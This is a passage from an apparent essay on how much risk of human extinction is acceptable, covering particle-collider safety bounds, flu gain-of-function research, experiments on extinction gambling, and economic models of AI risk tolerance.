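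Suppose, for illustration, that the Moon has undergone a million times as many relevant collisions as RHIC would produce in its lifetime. If RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a dangerous strangelet, collisions on the Moon should have made about a hundred. Since the Moon still exists, RHIC's chance is probably below about one in a million. The evidence is much stronger against another feared disaster, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. About 10^47 comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and RHIC was to make 2 × 10^11. Jaffe and colleagues therefore put that risk below 2 in 10^36.

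For strangelets, the comparison with the Moon has a weakness. A strangelet created by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move fast and probably break up in further collisions. RHIC collides two beams head on and might leave a strangelet nearly at rest, which could survive. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) avoids this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of these collisions would also leave slow strangelets, which would drift into newly forming stars and eventually make them explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often strangelets can form. But a strangelet that decayed after, say, a millionth of a second would never reach a star and might still do harm at RHIC.

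Each figure in the table is an upper bound on the chance of destroying the Earth in RHIC's planned ten years. The last column multiplies that bound by the 6 billion people then alive, as Kent did.

| Bound | Chance over ten years | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, most favourable assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, main bound | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
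| Jaffe and colleagues, less favourable assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, least favourable assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| The same, in the first version of the review | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |

### Kent's limit

In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven physicists wrote that even a bound of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent objected that their bound comes to 2 in a billion per year, which over 500 million years allows up to a 63% chance that the Earth would be destroyed. He found no sign that anyone had seriously asked how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead.

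His own answer started from a case people already agree about. No government would permit a collider that was certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, say, through a radiation leak, whatever physicists might learn from it. If society dislikes risk, a gamble that kills 120 people on average, by killing either everybody or nobody, is at least as bad. He concluded that Dar and colleagues' bound was not enough on its own to call the collider safe.

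Kent then looked for a limit consistent with existing policy. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk to the most exposed people until it was below one in a million a year, and a typical accident there would kill fewer than ten. Killing 6 billion people is about a billion times worse than killing five. Dividing one in a million by a billion gives a limit of 10^-15 a year, or one in a thousand trillion. A risk-neutral F-N line uses the same reasoning, but Kent started from a stricter rule than HSE's, and his limit is about a thousand times lower than the extended British-type line.

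Kent also allowed for people not yet born. If 10 billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, extinction would prevent 10^17 lives. That is 10 million times the present population, which lowers the limit to 10^-22 a year. Kent admitted that this step was controversial, partly because it is unclear who is harmed when people never come to exist. Only the lower limit depends on the answer.

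Jaffe and colleagues conceded some of Kent's criticisms. They removed the reassuring comments and wrote that they did not attempt to decide what upper limit would be acceptable. They now relied on theory and described the comparison with the Moon as extra evidence. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) had set out ways in which the bounds could fail, but Kent agreed that these did not weaken the theoretical arguments. He thought theory alone might be a defensible case for RHIC, but it was different from the case the laboratory had publicised, and he complained that, as far as he knew, Brookhaven had made no effort to get permission again on the new basis.

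Alvaro De Rújula rejected the calculation, telling *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. He was right if he meant that the result is not a forecast. As Kent himself said, the bounds show only how large the risk could be without contradicting what astronomers see, and the real risk may well be zero. But anyone who offers a bound as sufficient reassurance has to be willing to proceed even if the true risk is that high.

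Kent also considered the "asteroid test", which several people at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed. The idea is that asteroids like the one that killed the dinosaurs already pose a small risk of wiping out humanity, so an artificial risk well below that perhaps makes little difference. Kent replied that the near certainty that everyone alive will die within 120 years would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their agreement. His reply seems right to me as a matter of justice, and it counts against Kinchin's use of meteorites as a benchmark for reactors.

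A more serious objection is that physics might lead to discoveries that save a great many lives, and even a small chance of this could outweigh a risk of 10^-15. Kent accepted that a cost-benefit argument might justify a looser limit, but answered that the laboratory had claimed the risk was negligible, whereas benefits can only show that a risk is worth taking. He also thought further research before RHIC started would almost certainly have greatly lowered the bounds on the risk, so the choice was never simply between running RHIC and not running it.

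Even the Moon's survival is less reassuring than it first appears. In a note added in 2015, Kent observed that the published bounds correspond to an average of one disaster on the Moon so far. At that rate, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. For 95% confidence, the physicists would have had to make every bound three times higher.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that people would find the Earth intact even if planet-destroying disasters were common, because nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. They tried to correct for this by using the Earth's age, arguing that if such disasters were frequent, most intelligent species would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. They concluded that natural disasters of this kind strike a planet less than once in a billion years. They put the risk from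 accelerators at least a thousand times lower, at no more than 10^-12 a year, and called it "reassuringly small".

Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the correction contained a fundamental error. If planets face a constant danger only after they form, a young planet and an old one are equally likely to survive their next billion years, so the Earth's age is no evidence of how large the danger is. The argument works only for disasters that could sterilise a region of space before any planet existed there. Kent also disputed the factor of a thousand, and he was not reassured by 10^-12, which is a thousand times his limit.

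### When the safety argument is wrong

A physicist who calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance has assumed that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what happens without that assumption. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

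The safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, which brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Improving the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

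The correction matters only when the reported risk is very small. If the reported risk is 10%, the same chance of a mistake changes it only to about 9.99%.

The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. In 1954 the American Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

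Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to derive their bound on the risk from RHIC. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk they calculated.

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, faced the same question in 2008 before it started the Large Hadron Collider. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the collider's whole experimental programme about 100,000 times on Earth and 10^31 times across the universe. It found "no basis for any concerns" but gave no probability of disaster. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote it, later spoke in Oxford of probabilities below 10^-40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). By the formula, a figure that small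 applies only if the physicists are right, and it adds almost nothing to the total risk.

Ord and colleagues rearranged the formula to find what would make the collider acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, the acceptable risk of killing all 6.5 billion people then alive is about 1 in 6.5 million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They said nobody really knew that chance, and thought it too bold to assume it was so low without a further argument.

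I find this part of their case less convincing than the formula. Even if the report were flawed, a black hole would be unlikely to destroy the Earth. The collider would also have to make black holes, which requires space to have extra dimensions, and they would have to be stable, which contradicts what physicists expect from quantum mechanics. Someone could reasonably put the chance of disaster given a flaw at one in a billion, and the collider would then pass easily. The formula does show that no single argument can demonstrate a risk as low as Kent's 10^-15. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below one in 100 billion, and any estimate of that chance is a matter of judgement.

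As a remedy, Ord and colleagues recommended using several arguments that would not fail together, and they praised CERN's work on black holes for doing this. Physicists expect any black holes made in a collider to evaporate at once. If they lasted, they should carry an electric charge, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped the ones that cosmic rays make and would show the damage. If they lasted and were neutral, dense stars would have stopped them, and astronomers can see that these stars survive. Three independent arguments that each had a 1% chance of being wrong would all be wrong only once in a million times, but CERN's arguments share some theory and so are not fully independent. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) extended the analysis to a proposed collider about seven times as powerful as CERN's.

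Critics objected that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the objection concerns tiny probabilities, while the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are much larger.

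### Research on pandemic viruses

The collider disasters depend on unknown physics, but flu pandemics happen several times a century and laboratory workers do catch the viruses they study. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between ferrets through the air. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to learn whether it could become a pandemic virus, partly to help health officials watch for the danger and prepare vaccines.

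In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk from this kind of work. American high-security laboratories handling dangerous pathogens had recorded four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic. Multiplying these gives each laboratory a roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. They thought such a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, that is 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

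Fouchier replied in 2015 that his own laboratory would start a pandemic less than once every 33 billion years. His estimate of the probability is at least 3 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Even if that pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, the expected toll would be about 0.04 deaths a year.

Most of the gap comes from the choice of evidence. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the accident record of many laboratories working with many pathogens. Fouchier argued that this record is weak evidence about the risk from a small, experienced team in a specially built facility, with vaccinated staff, antiviral drugs on hand and plans to isolate anyone exposed. He lowered his risk estimate for each precaution. Each reduction is reasonable alone, but multiplying them together assumes that the precautions fail independently. A worker who doesn't notice an exposure may also fail to take the drugs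 or go into isolation. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a careful institution by ordinary standards, found that it had sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1.

Ord and colleagues' formula is useful here because the chance of harm if the safety argument fails can be estimated from accident records, whereas for the physics experiments it was a guess. Suppose there is a 99% chance that Fouchier is right and a 1% chance that the general accident record is the better guide. Even with the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's probabilities, the yearly chance of a pandemic is then about one in a million, 33,000 times Fouchier's figure. If a pandemic could kill up to 1.4 billion people, that means up to 1,400 expected deaths a year.

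Governments have regulated this research without adopting anyone's figure for the risk. In 2012 the Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could publish. The researchers voluntarily stopped the work for a year. In October 2014 the United States suspended new federal funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible, and lifted the suspension in December 2017. Under the rules that replaced it, officials had to find that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would answer the question equally well. The Biden administration issued a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to pause funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and replace that policy within 120 days, but they missed the deadline.

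None of these American rules sets a maximum probability of a pandemic or a maximum number of expected deaths. Such a limit would have decided little, because estimates of the risk differ by a factor of millions. Reviewers can often judge whether a safer method exists without knowing the absolute risk, and Fischhoff recommended comparing options in this way.

### Deciding for everyone

Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, noticed that American agencies are much stricter with others than with themselves. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often act when a private company's product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. The Department of Energy started RHIC after a review whose worst upper bound on the chance of killing everybody was 1 in 10,000. The comparison is a little unfair, because the reviewers thought on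 theoretical grounds that the real risk was far smaller, but no outside body had to agree with them.

An American could not easily have challenged the decision in court either. The government can't normally be sued without its permission, and the law that allows negligence claims exempts policy choices and provides compensation only after the damage. The threat of having to pay compensation doesn't deter an agency when the damage would kill the people who might claim it. Johnson argued that judges should be able to review such experiments, because agency scientists have careers and budgets at stake and are prone to misjudge the risks of their own work. Kent wanted acceptable limits on risk to be settled well in advance, and wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate.

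These reforms would make the judgement less partial, but billions of people outside the country making it would still be exposed to the risk. Virologists in one city can start a worldwide pandemic, and an American court or a Dutch licensing office is accountable at most to its own country's citizens.

One defence is that expected benefit can replace consent that nobody could realistically collect. If research raises everyone's chance of dying in a pandemic by one in a million and lowers their chance of dying of flu by two in a million, each person should want it, and asking them would be a formality. The argument has some force, because refusing the research also makes a choice for people without asking them, including those a better vaccine would have saved. A rule requiring everyone's actual consent would also let a single person stop almost anything.

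But the example works because it gives everybody the same gain, measured in the same terms as the risk. Colliders mostly produce knowledge, which physicists value more than other people do. Vaccines reach rich countries first. Someone who cares about more than their own survival may also refuse a gamble that improves their own odds, because losing it would kill their children and everyone else along with them. A calculation of total benefit hides these differences between people, much as Starr's averages hid the people living near a power station.

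Lipsitch and another epidemiologist, Alison Galvani, compared the flu experiments to medical research on human beings and appealed to the Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors. The code allows an experiment only if it promises results for the good of society that no other method can provide, and if its risks are in proportion to the importance of the problem. It also requires each subject's voluntary consent, however large the expected benefit. Doctors do treat unconscious patients without consent when the treatment is for the patient's own good and waiting would be dangerous. Compton and his colleagues could claim a similar exception, since they were fighting a war and had to keep the bomb secret. The people running colliders and flu laboratories had time to ask the public what risk it would accept, but they didn't.

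## How people decide when one loss ends everything: experiments of 2019 to 2025

The public had little say over colliders or flu research, and few people have thought about what chance of ending the world they would accept. Psychologists have recently studied the question indirectly, by giving people small, artificial choices in which one bad outcome ends everything and comparing their choices with the mathematically best ones.

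Earlier research gave conflicting predictions, as Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) noted in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight when they read about them, which should make them cautious. But they also tend to consider one choice at a time and forget what else they could have earned, which should make them bold, because a gamble usually pays better until it goes wrong. People also give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience, and this problem is extreme with extinction, which nobody alive has experienced.

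### The extinction gambling task

Each player made 100 choices between two lotteries. The safe one gave an equal chance of nothing or 1p. The risky one gave a 47.5% chance of nothing, a 47.5% chance of 10p and a 5% chance of "extinction", after which the player could win no more. Players who went extinct kept their past winnings in the version called Keep and forfeited them in the version called Lose.

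Players knew all the odds and the number of rounds, and had 20 practice rounds first. When a player went extinct, the piggy bank on the screen turned into a mushroom cloud, and the player still had to click through the remaining rounds without earning anything. Maier and colleagues excluded people who failed checks of attention and understanding, which left 157 of the 196 who signed up, 90 in Keep and 67 in Lose. Players earned $1.50 for about ten minutes, plus whatever was in the piggy bank.

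### When the gamble is worth taking

Let r be the average payoff of the risky choice if the player survives it, s the average payoff of the safe choice, p the chance of ruin, and V the amount the player can expect to win in later rounds. The safe choice is worth s + V. The risky choice is worth (1 − p)(r + V), because with probability p the player gets neither the payoff nor the future. Someone who wants the highest average winnings should therefore gamble only if

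V < ((1 − p)r − s) / p

In this game r is 5p, s is 0.5p and p is 5%, so the limit is (4.75 − 0.5) / 0.05 = 85p.

In Keep, V is zero in the last round, so a player should gamble then. Working backwards, V grows with the number of rounds left. It is 84.5p with 43 rounds left, just under the limit, and 85.1p with 44. The best policy is to play safe for 56 rounds and gamble in the remaining 44. It earns 113p on average, compared with 94p for always gambling and 50p for never gambling. This policy leads to extinction 90% of the time, and it is sensible only because the game stops after 100 rounds, so a player near the end has little left to lose.

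In Lose, past winnings W are also at stake, so gambling is worthwhile only while V + W is below 85p. This limit is exact if the player plans to play safe afterwards, and a close approximation otherwise. At the start, W is zero and safe play would bring about 50p, so gambling is the better choice. Each win adds 10p to W, and V + W reaches 85p after about four wins. A player who gambles until the fourth win and then plays safe has a 67% chance of surviving, the same as Maier and colleagues found by simulating the best policy. This player wins about 58p on average.

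Solving the same inequality for p gives the largest chance of ruin worth taking, (r − s) / (r + V). The table uses the game's payoffs and varies only how much the player can still win.

| Future winnings at stake | Largest chance of ruin worth taking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% |
| 85p | 5% |
| £10 | 1 in 220 |
| £1,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| £1 million | 1 in 22 million |

The acceptable chance of a loss shrinks as the amount at stake grows. Once the future is worth much more than the prize, doubling the future's value halves the acceptable risk. Doubling the extra benefit from the gamble doubles the acceptable risk, whereas Starr's cube rule would multiply it by eight. Economists who study growth and extinction make a similar comparison, using a society's future income instead of pence.

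### What the players did

In Keep, 23% of players survived all 100 rounds, compared with 10% under the best policy. In Lose, 57% survived, compared with 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Maier and colleagues concluded that people were risk-averse in Keep but took about the right amount of risk in Lose. Players in Lose began boldly and grew more careful, as the best policy requires. This surprised the researchers, who had not guessed that pattern before a computer worked it out. They linked the difference between the versions to the familiar finding that people avoid risks when choosing between gains and seek them when facing losses.

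"Risk aversion" is a slightly misleading name for what happened in Keep, because players seem to have been too bold in the first half and too timid in the second. Their 23% survival rate is what 29 gambles would produce, fewer than the 44 they should have taken. But at round 50, when the best policy is still to play safe, an estimated 47% of them chose the gamble. Maier, Kellen and colleagues reported in *Risky choices with potentially 'fatal' outcomes* (2023) that players of an early version of the task were "far too risk-seeking in early trials" and that many went extinct quickly.

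These mistakes also cost players very little. Gambling at round 50 in Keep costs a player 0.15p on average, and even in the first round it costs only 1.4p. Refusing to gamble in the last round costs 4.25p. Such small losses make it hard to infer a firm attitude to extinction from these choices.

The result in Lose is perhaps the more striking one for anyone interested in how much risk people accept. The policy with the highest average earnings makes about 8p more than never gambling, but carries a one in three chance of leaving with nothing. Fairly risk-averse players should therefore never gamble. The players instead behaved roughly as if they cared only about average earnings, although with 67 of them the true survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 69%.

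A longer paper on the same task, *Decision making under extinction risk* (2025), reports three experiments, including one type of disaster short of extinction. Players again chose broadly sensible strategies, but they chased losses, responded too little to the size of the stakes, and neglected the future earnings they were risking. The last error amounts to using too small a V, which makes too large a risk look acceptable.

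### Killing 80% and killing everyone

If acceptable risk depends on how much future could be lost, it matters whether people think about the future at all. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought killing everyone was far worse than killing 99%, because it would also destroy everything that might have followed, and he predicted that most people would disagree.

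Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested the prediction with an unspecified catastrophe that kills 80% of people, so that recovery would be more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, the catastrophe, and extinction. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which step was worse, from nobody dying to 80% dying or from 80% to everyone. Some participants read a different version of the story, but in every version shown to the general public, more than three-quarters gave this ranking. The table shows the share of those asked who thought the second step was worse.

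| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and much happier future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues inferred that people think first of the victims. Judged by the number of victims, extinction is only 1.25 times as bad as a catastrophe that kills 80% of people. People are more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad when there are fewer deaths to think about or when they are prompted to think about the future. Among 28 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause and ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% thought, without any prompt, that the step from 80% dead to extinction was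 worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead.

In a separate sample of 183 Americans, however, 78% called extinction bad, and on average they thought funding its prevention was somewhat more important than funding other areas of government, such as education and health care.

It is less clear which of the figures is the public's real view. The unprompted answer leaves out something most people would probably agree is relevant. But participants who got the reminder were told what to consider, and the last version describes a world without war, crime or sadness, which hardly anyone expects. No version described a long and miserable future, which might have moved answers the other way. In a blog post with the same title, Schubert called lay views on the subject relatively unstable, partly because most people haven't thought much about it.

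The question is also too coarse to be much help in setting a limit. Someone who thinks the second step is worse must think extinction is more than twice as bad as a catastrophe that kills 80%, but the answer does not show whether they think it is three times as bad or a hundred million times. Kent's limit for colliders fell by a factor of 10 million when he counted the people who would never be born, and the answers to this survey do not distinguish someone who agrees with him from someone who would only halve the limit.

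### Risks that multiply

A society that accepts several independent dangers must survive all of them, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. If ten technologies each carry an independent 5% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving all ten is about 60%. People who judge each technology alone may accept a total risk that they would have refused if offered it all at once.

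Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, studied how well people handle this multiplication. Their 2,072 American participants each played the director of an organisation with $100 million to divide among three independent threats to humanity. For each threat, participants were told the chance of disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that chance. Their task was to minimise the chance that any of the disasters happened.

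Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another, so its overall chance is 1.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% brings the total to 3.2%. Raising the 4% to 9% brings it to 3.6%, even though the increase is only 5 percentage points rather than 40. A gain against one threat matters only if humanity survives the others, so a gain against the deadlier threat is more likely to matter. The best plan is to spend first on the threat with the lowest ratio of current survival chance to the improvement that more money would bring.

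Participants gave more to threats that money could reduce most, but they spread the budget too evenly and gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. In a simple model of their choices, the current chance of survival had about a quarter of the weight it should have had, and the effect of money had about four-fifths. Elga and colleagues then reworded the problem in terms of survival, and told one group the factor by which the budget would multiply each chance of survival. Neither change helped, and 59% of that group failed a check question.

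This error matters more when the risks are larger. In an example that Elga posted on an online forum, the three disasters had chances of 98%, 91% and 57%, which left humanity less than a 0.1% chance of survival. A reader objected that real risks are much smaller, and that small risks can simply be added up. Elga agreed that the effect is modest when humanity has a better than 90% chance of surviving each threat. If the survival chances are 90% and 99%, raising the first by one percentage point is worth only 10% more than raising the second by one point.

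People make a related mistake with smaller risks. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, players faced 100 rounds with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of losing everything. Each 2p they spent in a round halved that round's risk. Suppose a player has 100p at stake. Against a 10% risk, the first 2p saves 5p on average and the second saves 2.5p, but a third would save only 1.25p, less than it costs, so the player should pay twice. Against a 5% risk the player should pay once, and against 2.5% not at all. This leaves all three risks at 2.5%. Players spent too much on the small risks and too little on the large ones, and went extinct more often than they would have under the best policy.

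### What pence can show

These games can show whether people understand the structure of the problem. Players partly did, since they treated losing the future differently from losing both the future and the past. The games also show the direction of some errors, which is useful to anyone who asks the public to set a limit on risk, as recent surveys about AI have done.

The games can't show how small a chance of real extinction people would accept. A player who went extinct lost only about a pound. The prize and the future at stake were in the same currency, and players knew the exact odds. They also had 20 practice rounds and a scheduled last round. Humanity has neither, and estimates of the odds can differ by a factor of millions, as they did for Fouchier's laboratory.

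The safe option in the extinction gambling task carried no risk. In life, refusing a technology leaves other dangers in place. Under the ruin rule, someone who expects those dangers to halve the value of the future may accept roughly twice the risk from the technology. Maier and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Perfors and Van Dam in which a rare disaster wiped out players' current earnings but let them carry on. When only the riskier lottery could bring the disaster, people mostly avoided that lottery, even more than was worthwhile. When both lotteries could bring it, people preferred the riskier one even where that was not worthwhile.

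Most importantly, the players gambled only with their own money. If ten people each expected to win 50p in later rounds, and one person's extinction meant extinction for all, each would have less than 85p to lose and so would gain on average by gambling. But the group would have 500p to lose and should forbid it. *Stage 1 Registered Report*, a plan for an experiment with no reported results yet, proposes to compare people playing alone with people in groups of this general kind, and to test whether voting helps the groups hold back.

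## How much extinction risk economic growth could justify: models of 2024 to 2026

The players in these games staked pence to win pence. Since 2023 economists have modelled the development of advanced AI as a gamble with the same structure, in which everybody stakes their life for a chance at a richer or longer one. Some people expect advanced AI to speed up economic growth enormously, and some of them also think it might kill everyone. Each model uses assumptions about how much people value wealth and survival to calculate the largest acceptable chance of extinction. The results range from about 1 in 700,000 to any chance below 100%.

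### The welfare rule

Let W₀ be the welfare people can expect without the technology, and W₁ the welfare they can expect if they adopt it and survive. With probability δ it kills everyone at once, and welfare is then zero. A planner, an imaginary official who wants the highest average welfare, should adopt it if

(1 − δ) × W₁ > W₀

The largest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − W₀/W₁. This is the ruin rule from the extinction games, with welfare in place of winnings. A technology that doubled welfare would justify any risk below 50%.

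Welfare does not rise in proportion to income, so the planner needs a utility function, a curve showing how well off people are at each level of consumption. Its shape depends on how much people value being alive at all and how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as they consume more.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, the Stanford economist Jones values a year of life at about six years of present consumption. Analysts commonly value an American life at about $10 million. Over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, about six times what an average American consumes. At that value, a person would want roughly 6% more consumption for life to accept a 1% chance of dying now. Such values usually come from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, the kind of evidence that Otway and Cohen found shaky for miners.

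Relative risk aversion measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If it is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If it is 2, every doubling adds half as much as the one before.

Suppose a technology would immediately and permanently raise everyone's consumption tenfold. Let present consumption be 1 and present utility be 6. With logarithmic utility, u = 6 + ln c, utility rises to 8.3, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/8.3, or 28%. With risk aversion of 2, u = 7 − 1/c, utility rises only to 6.9, and the largest acceptable risk is 13%. The table repeats the calculation for other gains.

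| Rise in consumption | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Hundredfold | 43% | 14.2% | 7.7% |
| Without limit | any risk short of certainty | 14.3% | 7.7% |

With risk aversion of 2, utility is 6 today and can never pass 7, however rich people become. They would risk losing 6 to gain at most 1, so the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of extinction is below one in seven. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so a large enough gain can justify any gamble. With risk aversion of 2, raising the gain from twofold to a hundredfold less than doubles the acceptable risk, whereas Starr's cube rule would predict a far larger increase.

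Nobody knows which utility curve is right at a hundred times present consumption, because economists estimate risk aversion from choices people make at the incomes they have now. Most of the estimates are above 1.

### Jones's cut-offs

In his first model, Jones supposed that AI raises growth to 10% a year and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. He called the risk figures "completely made up". Another year of use adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% chance of losing all future life, so it is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six at the start. With logarithmic utility this takes 40 years, by which time people consume 55 times as much and have run a 33% risk of extinction. With risk aversion of 2 it takes four and a half years, consumption rises by 57%, and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, using AI is never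 worthwhile in either case, because the threshold falls to five years of consumption and a year of life is already worth six.

Jones's second model is used to calculate the largest risk worth taking when people run it only once, on adopting AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows at 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and in some versions the death rate halves, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The planner discounts the future at about 1% a year, in addition to allowing for deaths.

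| | Risk aversion 1.01 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, lives twice as long | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, lives twice as long | 95% | 30% | 27% |

The 4.9% is lower than the 13% in the illustration because people without AI also get richer, only more slowly. With risk aversion of 2, the future is worth 325 in the model's units without AI, 342 with 10% growth and 350 with infinite consumption. If AI also halves the death rate, the value with 10% growth rises from 342 to 458. Extra years of life aren't limited by the ceiling on utility, and life is also what people are risking. With risk aversion of 2, halving the death rate would justify a 26% risk even if growth stayed at 2%.

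Even 4.9% is very high by regulators' standards. A member of the public exposed to risk at HSE's annual limit would take almost 500 years to accumulate that much.

Jones pointed out that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich ones. On his utility curve with risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes $10,000 a year, a quarter of the American average, has a utility of 3, compared with 6 for the average American. That person should accept a 55% risk of death for a tenfold rise in consumption, while the average American should accept 13%. But the same curve reaches zero at about $5,700 a year, which implies that anyone with less would be no worse off dead. Billions of people live on less than that and clearly consider their lives worth living. The curve may be reasonable for Americans, but it is a poor basis for a worldwide limit on risk.

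### Growiec and Prettner's stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner (2026) applied nearly the same rule in *The Economics of p(doom)* and got far lower figures. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) They compared a world that keeps growing at 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over the main decisions and growth rises to between 5% and 40%. They tried four values of risk aversion, and discount rates from 0.2% to 5% a year. In their preferred case, with risk aversion of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, the planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. One passage in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the table and the summary give 0.28%.

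Most of the gap between their results and Jones's comes from the value each places on a year of life. The last column below keeps their growth and discount rates but values a year of life at six years of consumption, as Jones does.

| Risk aversion | Growiec and Prettner | Same, with Jones's value of a year of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

Growiec and Prettner measured consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, below which people die, and set utility at zero there. Their results correspond to a starting point of about 47,000 times subsistence. If people now consume $47,000 a year, subsistence would be one dollar a year. At that starting point, people already have nearly all the welfare they could ever have, so no amount of growth is worth any real danger. A year of life would be worth about $17 million to someone who consumes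 $40,000 a year if risk aversion is 1.5, and $1.9 billion if it is 2. Nobody behaves as if a year of life were worth that much, so the last column is more believable, and the paper's near-zero tolerance comes mostly from its starting point.

They also asked how late a certain extinction would have to come for the gamble to be worthwhile. The answer is 196 years in the preferred case. At a discount rate of 3%, welfare two centuries away counts for about a four-hundredth as much as welfare today, so losing it barely affects the planner's decision. With logarithmic utility, the answer falls to 42 years. The planner would then choose 42 years of explosive growth followed by everyone's death over ordinary growth forever. That result is hard to accept as advice, and it suggests that a discount rate suited to roads and power stations doesn't suit extinction.

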